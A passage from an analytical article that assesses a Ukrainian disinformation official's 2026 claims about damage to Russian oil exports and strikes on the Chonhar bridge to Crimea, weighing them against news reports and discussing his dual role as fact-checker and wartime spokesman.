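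Kovalenko's figure might describe capacity out of action for a few days, but it does not describe a lasting loss. Euromaidan Press' *Russian refining output fell 9.2% in April* (2026) reports that Russia's seaborne crude exports rose again in April when the port attacks eased. The damage to refining lasted longer. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence was more careful than Kovalenko and wrote in *Hellish strikes on russia* that the March strikes had disrupted "a significant share" of oil exports through the Baltic.

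On 10 June 2026, Kovalenko announced that drones had destroyed the Chonhar bridge, the shortest road between occupied Crimea and the mainland, and accused the Russian authorities of trying to cover up the situation in Crimea. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Major blow to Russian logistics* (2026), drones first struck the bridge on 7 June. Traffic then resumed in both directions until a second attack on 9 June stopped it again. The occupation authorities then advised drivers to use other routes, so they were not hiding the closure itself.

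Dmytro Filatov, who commands a Ukrainian assault regiment, reported "critical damage" to the Chonhar Bridge, a weaker term than "destroyed", and said that cars and trucks could not cross, according to hromadske's *Ukrainian military confirm another attack on Chonhar Bridge; it sustained critical damage*. RBC-Ukraine's *Why strikes on Chonhar Bridge matter* (2026) presents satellite images as proof that the bridge was completely out of action.

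Ukrainian forces struck the bridge again on the night of 15 June. A Russian-installed official announced that the crossing had closed and later that it had reopened, while a Ukrainian source said that cars were using a temporary pontoon, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine hits two northeastern bridges to occupied Crimea overnight again* (2026). There is good evidence that the bridge was unusable on 10 June. The new attack five days later suggests that Ukraine's army still considered it worth hitting or expected the Russians to repair it.

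### An official on one side of the war

These claims raise the main objection to Kovalenko's public role. His job was to correct falsehoods, but he was also an officer and an official of a country at war, and he used the same channel and title to report its successes. People could rely on his corrections only if they believed he would also tell them unwelcome truths, but the oil figure he gave them was unsourced and favorable to Ukraine.

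His accurate statements about the dam and Chernihiv are weak evidence on this question, because in both cases the truth was also what Kyiv wanted people to hear. An official who cared only about morale would have posted much the same things. His remark about the recruitment offices is better evidence of candour, though it is only one example.

In Kovalenko's defence, nobody can rebut a false military claim without making a military claim. To usefully answer a rumour that Russia is about to attack Chernihiv, someone has to say where Russian troops are and how many there are, and a state official is likely to know that sooner than an outside fact-checker. Speed also matters, and Kovalenko addressed the fear of a flood two days before Syrota's reassurance. He did not pose as neutral, and news stories regularly gave his official position, while some gave his military rank.

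This is a good defence of his posts on the dam and Chernihiv, where a rumour was already frightening people, but not of the oil figure, which corrected no rumour. He could have made much the same claim while naming a source and saying that the loss was in capacity and might be temporary. The International Energy Agency's data contradict his figure, though the agency doesn't mention him, and the news sites that reported his percentages didn't ask where they came from. Mistakes like this also harm the Center's other work, because Russian propagandists can cite them the next time the Center calls one of their stories false.
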